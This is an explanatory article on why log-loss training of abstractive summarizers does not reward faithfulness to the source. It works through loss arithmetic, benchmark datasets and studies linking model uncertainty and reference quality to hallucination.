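# Why maximum-likelihood training of summarizers does not reward faithfulness to the source

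## How summarizers are trained and what faithfulness means

Automatic summarization uses a computer to produce a short text that carries the main information of a longer one. There are two broad approaches. Extractive systems build a summary out of passages copied from the source, usually whole sentences. Abstractive systems write new sentences and may use words that the source does not contain. Copying makes it easy to produce grammatical sentences, but as See, Liu and Manning (2017) point out in *Get To The Point*, only abstractive systems can paraphrase and generalize. Most research was extractive until about 2015, when neural networks made the abstractive approach practical.

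Neural summarizers write fluently, but their summaries have often included claims the source does not support. In *Faithful to the Original*, Cao, Wei and colleagues (2017) found made-up facts in nearly 30% of the outputs of a leading system at the time, and *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization* (2026) still describes faithfulness as a central challenge. One possible cause is the training method. Summarizers usually learn by imitating human-written summaries, and the score used to train them includes no check of the summary against the document.

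### Training on reference summaries

A summarizer is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most neural summarizers of the late 2010s had two parts, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns each token of the document into a list of numbers that represents the token in its context. The decoder writes the summary one token at a time. At each step, it uses the encoder's output, weighting some parts of the document more than others, to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary (50,000 words in See and colleagues' main model). The decoder then adds a likely token to the summary and uses it when predicting the next one. Many systems use beam search, which keeps several high-probability partial summaries at each step and extends them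 in parallel.

A summarizer is trained on documents paired with reference summaries written by people. In a method called teacher forcing, the decoder receives the document and the reference's earlier words at every step, and predicts the reference's next word. Suppose a reference begins "A man and a child have been killed". After "A man and a", the decoder might give most of its probability to "woman". Training raises the probability of "child", and the next prediction starts from "A man and a child". When the summarizer is in use, there is no reference, so the decoder continues from its own earlier words, even if they are wrong.

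The quantity that training makes as small as possible is the log loss:

L = − Σ_t log p(y_t | y_1, …, y_(t−1), x)

Here x is the document, y_1, y_2 and so on are the tokens of the reference summary in order, and t is a position in that summary. The vertical bar means "given", so p(y_t | y_1, …, y_(t−1), x) is the probability that the network assigns to the reference's token at position t, given the document and all the reference's earlier tokens. Σ_t sums the terms over all positions. The log of a probability is never above zero, so the minus sign makes each token's contribution to the loss zero or positive. With natural logarithms, a token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, a token at 0.5 adds about 0.7, and a token at 0.01 adds about 4.6.

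L is a sum because the probability of the whole reference is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. A small L therefore means that the network gives the reference summary a high probability, hence the name maximum-likelihood training. L is also called negative log-likelihood or cross-entropy. Rush, Chopra and Weston (2015), in *A Neural Attention Model for Abstractive Sentence Summarization*, trained on this sum, although their network took in only the last five words of the summary at each step. See and colleagues divide the sum by the number of tokens, which keeps long summaries from counting for more than short ones. Rush and colleagues note in a footnote that the loss splits into one term per token only when the network is fed the reference's own words. As an alternative, they mention feeding it the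 words it predicts and training in the style of reinforcement learning.

Most of today's language models have no separate encoder. In these decoder-only models, a single network takes the document and the summary as one continuous text and predicts each token from everything before it. Developers first train the network to predict the next token in a very large body of text, then fine-tune it on summaries. The formula stays the same, with x as the earlier part of the text. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, fine-tuned decoder-only models on summaries of Reddit posts. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, used ordinary cross-entropy as the baseline for Llama 3, OLMo 2 and SmolLM2 models. Fine-tuned decoder-only models also produce unfaithful summaries. Seethakantha,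 Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, counted 29 hallucinations when they only prompted a Llama model to summarize hospital notes, and 57 after they fine-tuned it on clinicians' summaries.

### Faithful, factual and hallucinated

A summary is faithful if the source document supports everything in it. Unsupported content is called a hallucination. Paraphrases of the source and anything a reader could infer from it count as supported.

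*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes intrinsic hallucinations, which distort material in the source, from extrinsic ones, which add material from outside it. Its examples are summaries of a BBC article about the race for mayor of London. In the article, Zac Goldsmith, a Conservative member of Parliament, has won his party's nomination, his main rival is likely to be Labour's Sadiq Khan, and the sitting mayor, Boris Johnson, is due to step down the following year. One neural summarizer produced a sentence about "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". This is an intrinsic hallucination, because the article mentions both Khan and the office of mayor but does not say that Khan has held it. Another system produced "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith". The name "Nigel" is an extrinsic hallucination, because it does not appear in the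 article, and it is also false. A third system placed the election in 2016. The year is extrinsic too, because the article does not give it, but it is correct.

A statement is factual if it is true of the world, whether or not the source contains it. The year in the third summary is factual but unfaithful. If a document contains a false claim, a summary that repeats the claim is faithful but not factual. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), a study of how current language models depart from the documents they summarize, includes a prompt that requires such a summary by telling the model to report only what the document states and to add no judgement about whether the claim is true.

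Definitions of intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination vary slightly between papers, so counts of the two kinds are not always comparable. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines an intrinsic hallucination as output that contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one as output that the source neither supports nor contradicts. By that definition, "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" is arguably extrinsic, since the article does not rule out that Khan once held the office. The survey also notes that some researchers treat the source itself as the standard of fact, which makes "factual" and "faithful" mean the same thing.

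Researchers disagree about whether a summary may add true information that is not in the source. Maynez and colleagues accept such additions if they make the summary better, because human authors also draw on background knowledge. According to Ji and colleagues, most researchers are more cautious, because a reader cannot verify an extrinsic statement from the source. Seethakantha and colleagues give the example of a summary of hospital notes that contains "leg ultrasound negative" when the notes record no such result. The statement could be true of the patient, but nobody could confirm it from the notes. Faithfulness is a stricter requirement than factual accuracy, and the dispute over the log loss is about faithfulness.

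### The datasets

Maximum-likelihood training requires hundreds of thousands of document-summary pairs. Researchers have mostly obtained them by collecting existing texts that look like summaries, and four of these collections appear often in research on faithfulness.

| Dataset | What the model reads | What serves as the reference summary | Size | Length of reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | A BBC article without its opening sentence | The opening sentence | 226,711 pairs | 23 words on average |
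| CNN/DailyMail | A news article | The website's highlight bullets, joined together | About 312,000 pairs | 53 words on average |
| Gigaword | The first sentence of a news article | The headline | About 4 million training pairs | 8 words on average |
| Reddit TL;DR | A Reddit post | The poster's own short version | 123,169 posts after filtering | 24 to 48 tokens |

XSum's reference summaries can contain facts that are missing from their documents, because each reference was originally the opening sentence of the article. Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, collected BBC articles from 2010 to 2017, each of which starts with a one-sentence introduction, typically written by the article's author. They used that sentence as the summary and the rest of the article as the document. A journalist may put a full name, a place or a date in the introduction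 and never repeat it. In the London example, the human reference also contains "2016", but the remaining text does not. The references also differ from the documents in wording. In XSum, 36% of the words in the references do not occur in the document, compared with 17% for CNN and Daily Mail. For two-word sequences, the figures are 83% and about 54%.

Nallapati, Zhou and colleagues (2016) created CNN/DailyMail in *Abstractive Text Summarization using Sequence-to-sequence RNNs and Beyond*. They adapted a question-answering dataset by putting the human-written highlights of each story back in their original order. The articles are long, averaging 766 words. The reference summaries stay closer to the articles' wording, so systems that copy do well on this dataset.

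Rush and colleagues paired each Gigaword article's headline with its first sentence. They dropped a pair if the two texts shared no content word, or if the headline contained a byline, other editing marks, a question mark or a colon. None of these filters tests whether the sentence supports the headline. A headline writer can draw on the whole article, but the model sees only the first sentence.

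People on the discussion site Reddit label a short version of their own post "TL;DR", for "too long; didn't read". Stiennon and colleagues started with about 3 million posts, kept only those from forums that a general reader could follow, and restricted the length of the summaries to reduce the effect of length on quality comparisons.

### Three measures

*ROUGE* (2004) introduced a family of scores that count the words and word sequences a generated summary shares with human-written ones. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that the two texts have in common. In an example from Cao and colleagues, the source sentence is about Bosnian Muslims whose return home was on hold because the United Nations refugee agency (UNHCR) had pulled out of a joint scheme. The reference summary was "repatriation of bosnian moslems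 postponed", and the system's output was "bosnian moslems postponed after unhcr pulled out of bosnia". Four of the reference's five words appear in the output, which has nine words. ROUGE-1 combines the fractions 4/5 and 4/9 into a score of 0.57, which is high for this task, even though the output is wrong because the agency had left the scheme, not the country.

An entailment classifier estimates the probability that one text implies another. Maynez and colleagues trained one on pairs of sentences, then applied it to documents and their summaries. Its score needs no reference summary because the classifier compares the summary directly with the source.

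KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the average, over outputs drawn from the first distribution, of the log of each output's probability under the first distribution divided by its probability under the second. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Stiennon and colleagues use it as a penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point during further training.

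### The claim and four views of the fault

Maynez and colleagues wrote in 2020 that most summarization systems are trained to maximize the word-level log-likelihood of the reference summary, which "does not necessarily reward models for being faithful". They claim only that a low loss does not rule out hallucination, since a text that conflicts with the document can still have a reasonable likelihood. They add that models usually do not account for flaws in the training data, such as references that diverge from their documents.

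Researchers who accept the claim still disagree about where the fault lies, and each view comes with its own training method.

- The reference summaries are at fault: a model that imitates references with unsupported details learns to add such details, so the data or its use in training needs cleaning.
- The model must be shown wrong summaries: imitation of good examples never marks anything as an error, so training should also lower the probability of unfaithful text, as Huang and colleagues do.
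- Training must judge the model's own summaries: under teacher forcing the model never has to continue its own text, so it should write whole summaries in training and receive a score for each.
- People's judgements should be the target: the likelihood of human-written text is only a stand-in for quality, so training should draw on people's choices between summaries, as Stiennon and colleagues propose.

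The views overlap, and their supporters often hold more than one. Stiennon and colleagues, whose method fits the last view, also blame low-quality references and the fact that the model predicts each word from the reference's earlier words in training but from its own earlier words in use.

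## What the log loss punishes and what it ignores

All four views start from the fact that a summarizer can reach a low log loss and still write unfaithful summaries. To see how, suppose a news article reports that a factory in Leeds has closed and 40 people have lost their jobs there. The reference summary reads "Forty jobs lost as Leeds factory closes". For simplicity, each of its seven words counts as one token, and all logarithms are natural.

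### The loss at a single word

If the model gives "Forty" a probability of 0.5 at the first position, the loss there is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. The loss depends only on the probability of the reference's word, so it is the same whether the other 0.5 goes to "Around", the start of "Around forty jobs lost", which the article supports, or to "Fifty", which the article contradicts. But a model that gives "Fifty" a probability of 0.5 would report a false number half the time if it sampled its words, meaning it chose them at random in proportion to their probabilities.

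At the last position, the article supports "shuts" as well as "closes". A model that assigns 0.1 to "closes" and 0.9 to "shuts" adds 2.30 to the loss, while one that assigns 0.6 to "Forty" and 0.4 to "Fifty" adds 0.51. Favoring the harmless synonym therefore adds more than four times as much loss as a 40% chance of fabricating a number. The table adds up the loss at these two positions for three models that do equally well on the five words in between.

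| Model | "Forty" / "Fifty" | "closes" / "shuts" | Loss at the two words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly always right about the number, but expects "shuts" | 0.98 / 0.02 | 0.1 / 0.9 | 2.32 |
| Often wrong about the number, expects "closes" | 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.62 |
| Usually wrong about the number, expects "closes" | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.9 / 0.1 | 1.02 |

The most faithful of the three models has by far the highest loss. The model in the bottom row would write "Fifty jobs lost as Leeds factory closes" under beam search because that is its most probable summary, yet its loss is less than half the top-row model's.

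Training does reduce the probability of false words, however. Before a network produces probabilities, it computes a score z_v for every token v in the vocabulary, and then converts the scores:

p_v = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so raising one token's score lowers every other token's probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to a score is the rate at which the loss rises as that score rises, and training moves each score in the opposite direction. Ren, Wu and Zhu (2023), in *EMO*, give the gradient at one position:

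∂L/∂z_v = p_v − 1 if v is the reference's token, and p_v if it is any other token

Suppose "Forty" has probability 0.5, and "Fifty" and "Around" have 0.25 each. The gradients are −0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, so training raises the score of "Forty" and lowers the other two, with the same force on the false "Fifty" as on the true "Around". If "Fifty" had 0.4 and "Around" had 0.1, the gradient for "Fifty" would be four times as large, but only because "Fifty" was more probable, since the formula does not include whether the article supports a word.

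The downward pushes at a position add up to 1 minus the probability of the reference's word. They total 0.9 where "closes" has a probability of 0.1, and 0.4 where "Forty" has a probability of 0.6, so the model that expected a synonym for "closes" gets the larger correction.

Ren and colleagues object that the log loss treats all words other than the reference's as "equally incorrect", even synonyms. Their alternative uses a trained language model's numerical representations of words to measure how far each word is in meaning from the reference's word, and penalizes the model being trained in proportion to the average distance. "Shuts" would then receive a small penalty, but "Fifty" might too. Words such as "forty" and "fifty" occur in much the same contexts, so a language model is likely to represent them similarly, and closeness in meaning is a poor guide to whether a source supports a number.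 Ren and colleagues tested their method mainly on continuing a given text and on language-understanding tasks, and did not set out to measure faithfulness.

### The best defence of the log loss

These calculations use one article and one reference, but the number of lost jobs differs from story to story across a whole training set. A network that always favours "Forty" will do badly on most of them. To give the right number a high probability every time, it has to take the number from the article. Training with the log loss can therefore teach a network to be faithful if the references are faithful, even though the loss does not measure faithfulness.

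The argument becomes exact when the loss is an average over everything that human writers might produce. Let p_ref be the probability distribution of human summaries for a given document, and p_model the distribution that the network has learned. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, use the standard decomposition, which in rearranged form is:

expected loss = H(p_ref) + KL(p_ref || p_model)

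H(p_ref) is the entropy of the human summaries, the average of −ln p_ref(y) over the summaries y that people write. It measures how unpredictable those summaries are and does not depend on the model. The second term, the KL divergence, is never negative and is zero only when the model matches the human distribution. The expected loss is therefore lowest only when the model produces every possible summary exactly as often as human writers do.

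Such an ideal model would be exactly as faithful as its references. If no reference contained an unsupported claim, none of the model's sampled summaries would either, and if one reference in five did, so would one sample in five. (Beam search concentrates on the most probable summaries, which could be more or less faithful than the average reference.) On this reasoning, good references, enough data and a network capable of matching them would be sufficient, without a separate term for faithfulness in the training objective.

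The same averaging partly resolves the complaint about synonyms. Suppose 70% of writers would end the Leeds summary with "closes" and 30% with "shuts", while all of them would begin with "Forty". The average gradient on a token's score is then p_v − p_ref(v), the model's probability for the token minus the share of writers who would use it. For "shuts", the gradient is zero once the model's probability for it reaches 0.3, so training leaves it there. For "Fifty", which no writer uses, the gradient stays positive until the probability has fallen to zero. In the long run, training does treat true alternatives differently from false ones, because people write the true ones.

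Two things weaken this reply. Most summarization datasets have one reference per document, so the averaging takes place only across documents that the network treats as similar. Large errors in wording also still add more loss than large errors of fact. With the 70/30 split between "closes" and "shuts", no model can get below an average loss of 0.61 at the last word, the entropy of that split. A model that gives "closes" a probability of 0.1 and "shuts" 0.9 averages 1.64, which is 1.03 more than necessary. A model that gives "Forty" only 0.6 has an excess of 0.51, so misjudging how often journalists choose one of two good words adds twice as much avoidable loss as a 40% chance of a false number.

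For models that are close to the ideal, the log loss does offer a guarantee. Kang and Hashimoto cite Pinsker's inequality:

TV² ≤ ½ KL(p_ref || p_model)

TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to any set of summaries. One such set is all the unfaithful summaries, so if every reference is faithful and the KL divergence is 0.02, at most 10% of the model's samples are unfaithful. Kang and Hashimoto think this explains why the log loss works well on tasks with little uncertainty about the right output.

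Once the KL divergence reaches 2, the inequality guarantees nothing, because it allows a total variation distance of 1, at which every sample could be unfaithful. The divergence adds up across the words of a summary, so an avoidable excess of only 0.1 per word comes to 2.3 over the 23 words of an average XSum reference. Developers cannot easily measure this divergence, because they observe the total loss and do not know how much of it is entropy.

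### How little a fabrication costs

Consider a model that writes like a human 90% of the time and fabricates the other 10%. Its distribution is

p_model = 0.9 p_ref + 0.1 q

where q produces only summaries with made-up facts. Whatever q contains, the model gives each human summary at least 0.9 times the probability that p_ref gives it. Its loss on any reference is therefore at most −ln 0.9 = 0.105 above the ideal model's. That is the charge for the whole summary, about 0.015 for each word of the Leeds headline. It is also what a model pays for giving 0.9 instead of 1 to a single word.

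If all the references are faithful, log loss always penalizes a model for giving probability to unfaithful summaries. A model that gives them 10% of its probability has an excess loss of at least 0.105, since the references all lie in the remaining 90%. A perfect optimizer with unlimited data would remove this excess. In practice, training also reduces many other errors at the same time, and correcting most of them lowers the loss more.

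The argument about mixtures comes from research on images. In *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) consider a model that outputs white noise 99% of the time and images from a good model the rest. They credit an earlier paper by van den Oord and Dambre. The mixture's loss is at most ln 100, or 4.61, higher than the good model's. They note that the difference in loss between two models can run into the thousands for images of 32 by 32 pixels.

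Fabricating 99 summaries in every 100 raises a summarizer's log loss by at most 4.61 per summary. The loss also rises by 4.61 if the model gives a probability of 0.1 instead of 1 to two of the reference's words because it expected synonyms. If the mixture instead copies a sentence from the article 99% of the time, its summaries are almost always faithful, and its excess loss is again at most 4.61. Theis and colleagues make the corresponding point about images. So a summarizer that nearly always fabricates and one that nearly always copies can have the same loss. Theis and colleagues conclude that likelihood and sample quality are largely independent when the data have many dimensions. A headline has far fewer dimensions than an image, and an excess of 4.61 would be conspicuous on seven words, though an excess of 0.105 would be easy to miss.

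The log loss penalizes a model far more for failing to cover what people write than for fabricating. If a model gives zero probability to one real reference, its loss on that reference is infinite, and so is its average loss, as Kang and Hashimoto note. Converting scores to probabilities never yields exactly zero, but a reference with a probability of one in a million still has a loss of 13.8, about 130 times the penalty for fabricating a tenth of all summaries. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) describes the log loss as a coverage metric because a low loss requires the model to cover as much of the reference distribution as possible.

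A network that cannot match the human distribution exactly will therefore tend to spread its probability too widely. Theis and colleagues illustrate this by fitting a single bell curve to points that fall into separate clusters. The curve with the lowest log loss stretches over all the clusters and puts much of its probability in the empty space between them. Fitting with two other measures gave a curve that matched one cluster well and missed the rest of the data. For a summarizer, the empty space is text that no human would have written about the document. Log loss also trains the summarizer to give probability to unfaithful references, which is central to the view that the data are at fault.

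These worst cases show what a low loss permits. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) similarly concludes from a bound published in 2020 that, in the worst case, a small loss may give little control over what a model generates. The mixture argument does not show that training produces a model that fabricates on a tenth of its documents.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that ordinary training should be expected to produce some errors, even on data that contain none. They agree that a model identical to its training distribution would make no errors, but say that it "would require prohibitively large training data". Their proof links writing to a simpler task, deciding whether a given response is valid. Take a test set in which half the responses are valid ones from the training distribution and half are errors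 picked at random. Call a response valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold, and let m be the share of the test set that this rule gets wrong. Then:

error rate of the model's own responses ≥ 2m − (most valid responses to any prompt / fewest errors for any prompt) − δ

The last term, δ, measures poor calibration. It compares how much probability the model and the training distribution each give to the responses above the threshold. Kalai and colleagues show that log-loss training tends to make δ small, because if it were large, the network could lower its loss by scaling those probabilities up or down. With δ near zero and many more possible errors than valid responses, a model whose probabilities do not separate valid responses from errors must generate errors. A system that answers "I don't know" to everything can avoid errors, but only because it is badly calibrated,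 and its log loss would be high.

The theorem covers responses to a prompt, so the prompt could be an article and an error could be an unfaithful summary. The theorem does not specify how large m is for summarizers, and a document has many faithful summaries, so the fraction in the middle may not be negligible. One of Kalai and colleagues' examples resembles summarization because the prompt contains the answer. In ten trials, the language model DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". They attribute such mistakes to a model that fits the task poorly, and errors about obscure birthdays to facts that follow no pattern.

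### When the source leaves a word open

Now suppose that the Leeds article mentions job losses but gives no number, while the references for such stories usually do. Half begin with "Dozens", 30% with "Hundreds" and 20% with "Forty", and nothing in the article indicates which applies. The network minimizes its expected loss by giving the three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which makes the average loss 1.03. Another model might put 0.9 on "Jobs", to begin "Jobs lost as Leeds factory closes", and share the remaining 0.1 among the other three words in the same proportions. Its average loss would be 3.33. Leaving the number out is the faithful choice, but it raises the average loss by 2.30 per summary. A model trained to reach the lower loss would begin with "Dozens" whenever it picked the most likely word.

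Unfaithful references can lead the network to guess a number that is missing from the article. The network can also guess when the number is in the article but it fails to find it, for instance in the middle of a long text, because it then predicts as if the number were missing.

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) describe the prediction that minimizes the loss when a model cannot work out the answer as an intelligent "blind guess". It depends on the answers in the training examples that the model could not work out, not on the particular question. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions and varied only the unfamiliar examples, those on which the model had done badly before fine-tuning. When the correct answers to these examples were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, the model's predictions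 on unfamiliar test questions approached an even spread. When half were B and half were C, the predictions approached the same split.

In a second experiment, on short trivia questions, Kang and colleagues replaced the answers to unfamiliar training examples with "I don't know". The fine-tuned model gave that reply more often as the test questions became less familiar. A comparison model was trained on the same number of "I don't know" labels, but without the link to familiarity, and gave that reply at about the same rate on easy and hard questions. The results match the arithmetic closely, but they concern facts that a model must recall, whereas a summarizer is given the source document.

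Evidence from summarization itself comes from van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022), in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*. They measured a model's uncertainty at each word by the entropy of its prediction, −Σ_v p_v log p_v, which is near zero when one token has almost all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. They used 500 XSum summaries in which Maynez and colleagues' annotators had marked the unsupported passages. Entropy was higher at the first word of an unsupported passage than at supported words:

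| Model | First unsupported word | Supported words |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained only on XSum | 4.197 | 3.689 |
| BART, pretrained on other text and fine-tuned on XSum | 3.115 | 2.390 |

The standard errors are at most 0.065, so chance does not explain the gaps. But the 500 summaries were human references, which the models scored word by word. These two models were less certain where a journalist had added information from outside the article, as expected of any model that uses the article. This does not establish that the models' own fabrications begin at uncertain points.

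Entropy can also be high when all the likely words are suitable. *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation* (2021) divides the entropy at a word into a part from choosing among suitable words and a part from probability on unsuitable ones. A model split evenly between two words has an entropy of 0.69 whether the words are "closes" and "shuts", where it has no chance of being wrong, or "Forty" and "Fifty", where it is wrong half the time.

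Van der Poel and colleagues suggest that an uncertain model falls back on words that were common in its training data. To test this, they lowered the scores of words that would be likely in any summary. Whenever the summarizer's entropy passed a threshold, they subtracted from each candidate word's score a multiple of the log probability that a separate language model, which could not see the article, gave that word. In the XSum-only model, the scores of unsupported words in the human references fell by 0.50, and those of supported words by 0.35. In BART both fell by 0.07, and only the first words of unsupported passages fell further, by 0.13. On newly generated summaries, one automatic measure of factual accuracy rose slightly for both models and another fell. Van der Poel and colleagues trust the measure that rose, because its detector was built for XSum, but the results only weakly support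 their explanation.

More specifically, the model may fall back on the usual vocabulary of the article's topic. *Mitigating Hallucination in Abstractive Summarization with Domain-Conditional Mutual Information* (Chae, Choi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a BBC article in which an adviser to the Scottish Chambers of Commerce says that many Scottish businesses will have a successful 2017. With van der Poel and colleagues' method, the summarizer wrote that the organisation had "issued a warning about the outlook for the economy". Chae and colleagues attribute the word "warning" to its frequency in economic news. They also cite *Don't Say What You Don't Know* (King, Shen and colleagues, 2022) for the observation that summarizers tend to reuse a template for each topic.

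Chae and colleagues therefore subtracted the probability that a language model gave each word based on three keywords from the article. With this method, the summary said that the Chambers expected a "successful" year. Chae and colleagues used AlignScore, a trained model that estimates whether one text supports another, to score BART's summaries of 11,333 XSum articles. Ordinary beam search scored 60.02, van der Poel and colleagues' method 60.09, and the keyword method 60.78. The keyword method's gain is statistically significant, but they call their improvements "relatively modest".

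The gain is also only indirect evidence that topic vocabulary causes fabrication. When Chae and colleagues used random words from the article instead of the keywords, the score was 60.47, which kept more than half of the improvement over beam search. Random words from an article also carry some information about its topic, so this result does not refute the explanation, but other explanations remain possible. In a manual check of 500 articles, 57 summaries had mistakes in numbers, names or statistics even though the keywords suited the topic. The Leeds example would belong to that group, since "Forty" and "Fifty" fit a story about redundancies equally well.

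Both studies used small summarizers that predate today's language models. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) compared 46 measures of uncertainty and found that the link between uncertainty and hallucination is less dependable than the BART figures suggest. One of their four tests used RAGTruth, a collection of summaries, answers and descriptions in which people have marked the claims that the source does not support. They report AUROC, the probability that a response with a hallucination gets a higher uncertainty score than a response without one. A measure that does no better than chance scores 0.5.

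Uncertainty was least informative on RAGTruth. One of the simplest measures is in effect a model's log loss on its own response. For Mistral 7B, this measure remained useful when Agnimo and colleagues compared responses of similar length, with an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.75. For two Llama 2 models, it was close to chance or worse. For the larger Llama 2 model, the number of words in the response predicted hallucination better than any of the 46 measures, with an AUROC of 0.75. Measures built on the subtraction that van der Poel and colleagues use were often among the worst. The three models date from 2023, and Agnimo and colleagues gave each response a single score, so they did not test whether uncertainty rises at the word where a fabrication begins.

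Average uncertainty can hide such a rise. If a model is certain of six words in the Leeds headline and guesses the seventh, the average is still low. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) report that the spread of a response's word-by-word entropies, and especially the highest values, contains information about hallucination that the average does not.

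In *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, Ansari and Agrahari (2026) propose an explanation for the mixed results that fits the arithmetic of the log loss. They tested four language models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, in systems that retrieve passages and answer questions from them. Their main measure was perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss per token. When the passages contained the answer and the researchers had a model insert a false name, date or number, the altered answers had higher perplexity, with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.91. This matches the original Leeds article, where the text determines the number and makes "Fifty" improbable. On human-labelled answers from RAGTruth, the average AUROC was 0.58, so altered answers are probably easier to detect than the errors models make unprompted.

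Ansari and Agrahari then gave the models only the top-ranked passage, which often lacked the decisive fact. For two combinations of model and dataset, this reversed the relationship, and unsupported answers tended to have lower perplexity than supported ones (AUROCs of 0.29 and 0.20). Each sample had only 100 answers, and language models labelled them. But adding a second passage to the input raised both AUROCs to about 0.75. In some of the reversed cases, the model had filled the gap with a plausible answer from its training data and given it a high probability, although nothing in the passage supported it.

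## The view that the reference summaries are at fault

When references usually contain a detail that the article lacks, a model can lower its log loss by guessing that detail. Many researchers therefore blame hallucination mainly on the references. In their view, a summarizer invents names and dates because it was trained on summaries whose writers added names and dates from outside the document. Training methods based on this view keep the log loss but change which references, or which words in them, count towards it.

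### Signs that models learn to hallucinate from references

Maynez and colleagues supplied much of the evidence. They picked 500 articles at random from XSum's test set and collected five summaries of each: the reference and the outputs of four systems. Three trained annotators, instructed to judge only hallucination, compared each of the 2,500 summaries with its article and marked unsupported passages as intrinsic or extrinsic. The table gives the share of summaries in which all three annotators marked at least one word.

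| Writer of the summary | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC journalists (the references) | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% |
| Recurrent network that can copy words from the article | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% |
| Convolutional network that also uses the article's topics | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% |
| Transformer trained only on XSum | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% |
| Transformer that started from the pretrained model BERT | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% |

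More than three quarters of the references contain something that the article does not support. The systems' rates are all within four percentage points of the references' rate, and the journalists who wrote the references added outside information more often than any of the systems did, which is what imitating the references would produce.

Imitation explains the intrinsic errors less well. The systems distorted the article's own content more than twice as often as the journalists did, which Maynez and colleagues attribute to poor understanding of the document. Some of the journalists' "distortions" were also harmless. For example, a reference might say "President Obama" when the article mentions Barack Obama and the office of president without connecting them.

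Annotators also checked the systems' hallucinated summaries against Wikipedia and Google, and found that over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. Maynez and colleagues presumed, by contrast, that the journalists' additions were true. Journalists add facts they know, and a model trained on their summaries learns that a summary should contain such facts, but often has no way to determine what they are.

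All four systems learned from the same references, so the study could not show how faithful references would have changed the results. But the pretrained model's lower rate shows that the model also matters, and Maynez and colleagues blame both the data and the models.

Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021) compared several datasets in *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*. They used software to find the named entities in each reference summary, such as people, places and organizations, and calculated the share that also appear in the source. They then fine-tuned BART on each dataset and calculated the same share for the model's summaries.

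| Dataset | Reference entities found in the source | BART's entities found in the source |
|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 96.5% | 99.4% |
| Newsroom (news articles and their summaries) | 90.6% | 97.0% |
| XSum | 79.0% | 93.6% |

The model does worse on datasets with worse references, but the datasets also differ in other ways, including how far their references depart from the article's wording. The two columns are not directly comparable, because Nan and colleagues tested BART only on articles whose references had passed their entity check.

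Models trained on reference summaries with unsupported details can learn to produce such details themselves. *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation* (Flores and Cohan, 2024) gives an example from summaries of Cochrane medical reviews. Some of the references contain the phrase "The evidence is current to", followed by a date that the model's input does not include. After fine-tuning, models wrote the same phrase with incorrect dates.

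Cao, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Rejection for Abstractive Text Summarization*, give an example from XSum. The reference for an article about a planned cancer research centre in Manchester mentions £12.8m of government funding, but the article gives no amount. BART's six best beam-search candidates all said that the University of Manchester "has been awarded" money for the centre, and differed only in the sum (£3.5m, £1.3m, £1.2m, £1.5m, £5m or £4.5m). BART had learned to include a sum in such a sentence, but the article gave it no basis for choosing one.

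If models learn to hallucinate from reference summaries, they should hallucinate more as their own summaries come to resemble the references. In *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models*, Goyal, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested how summaries change during fine-tuning. They trained BART and a similar model, PEGASUS, on XSum, CNN/DailyMail and a collection of media interviews. At ten points in training, each model summarized 800 documents. They measured copying by the overlap of word sequences with the source, and errors with a classifier from Goyal and Durrett (2021), *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*. They expected errors to be most common at the start of training and then become rarer.

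On XSum, by contrast, BART copied heavily at first, but after a tenth of its training it copied about as little as the references do, and its copying then levelled off. Over the rest of training, its ROUGE-1 score kept rising, from 41.9 to 44.7, while factual errors gradually increased. So for most of the training, BART's summaries grew more similar to the references and less faithful to the articles, and a change in copying does not explain the loss of faithfulness.

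Goyal and colleagues also tracked the probability BART gave to individual words in the references during training. One article describes a suspect package at an office in Belfast. BART learned early to predict "package", which the article supports, with high confidence. It learned "Party", an unsupported word in the same reference, only later and with less confidence.

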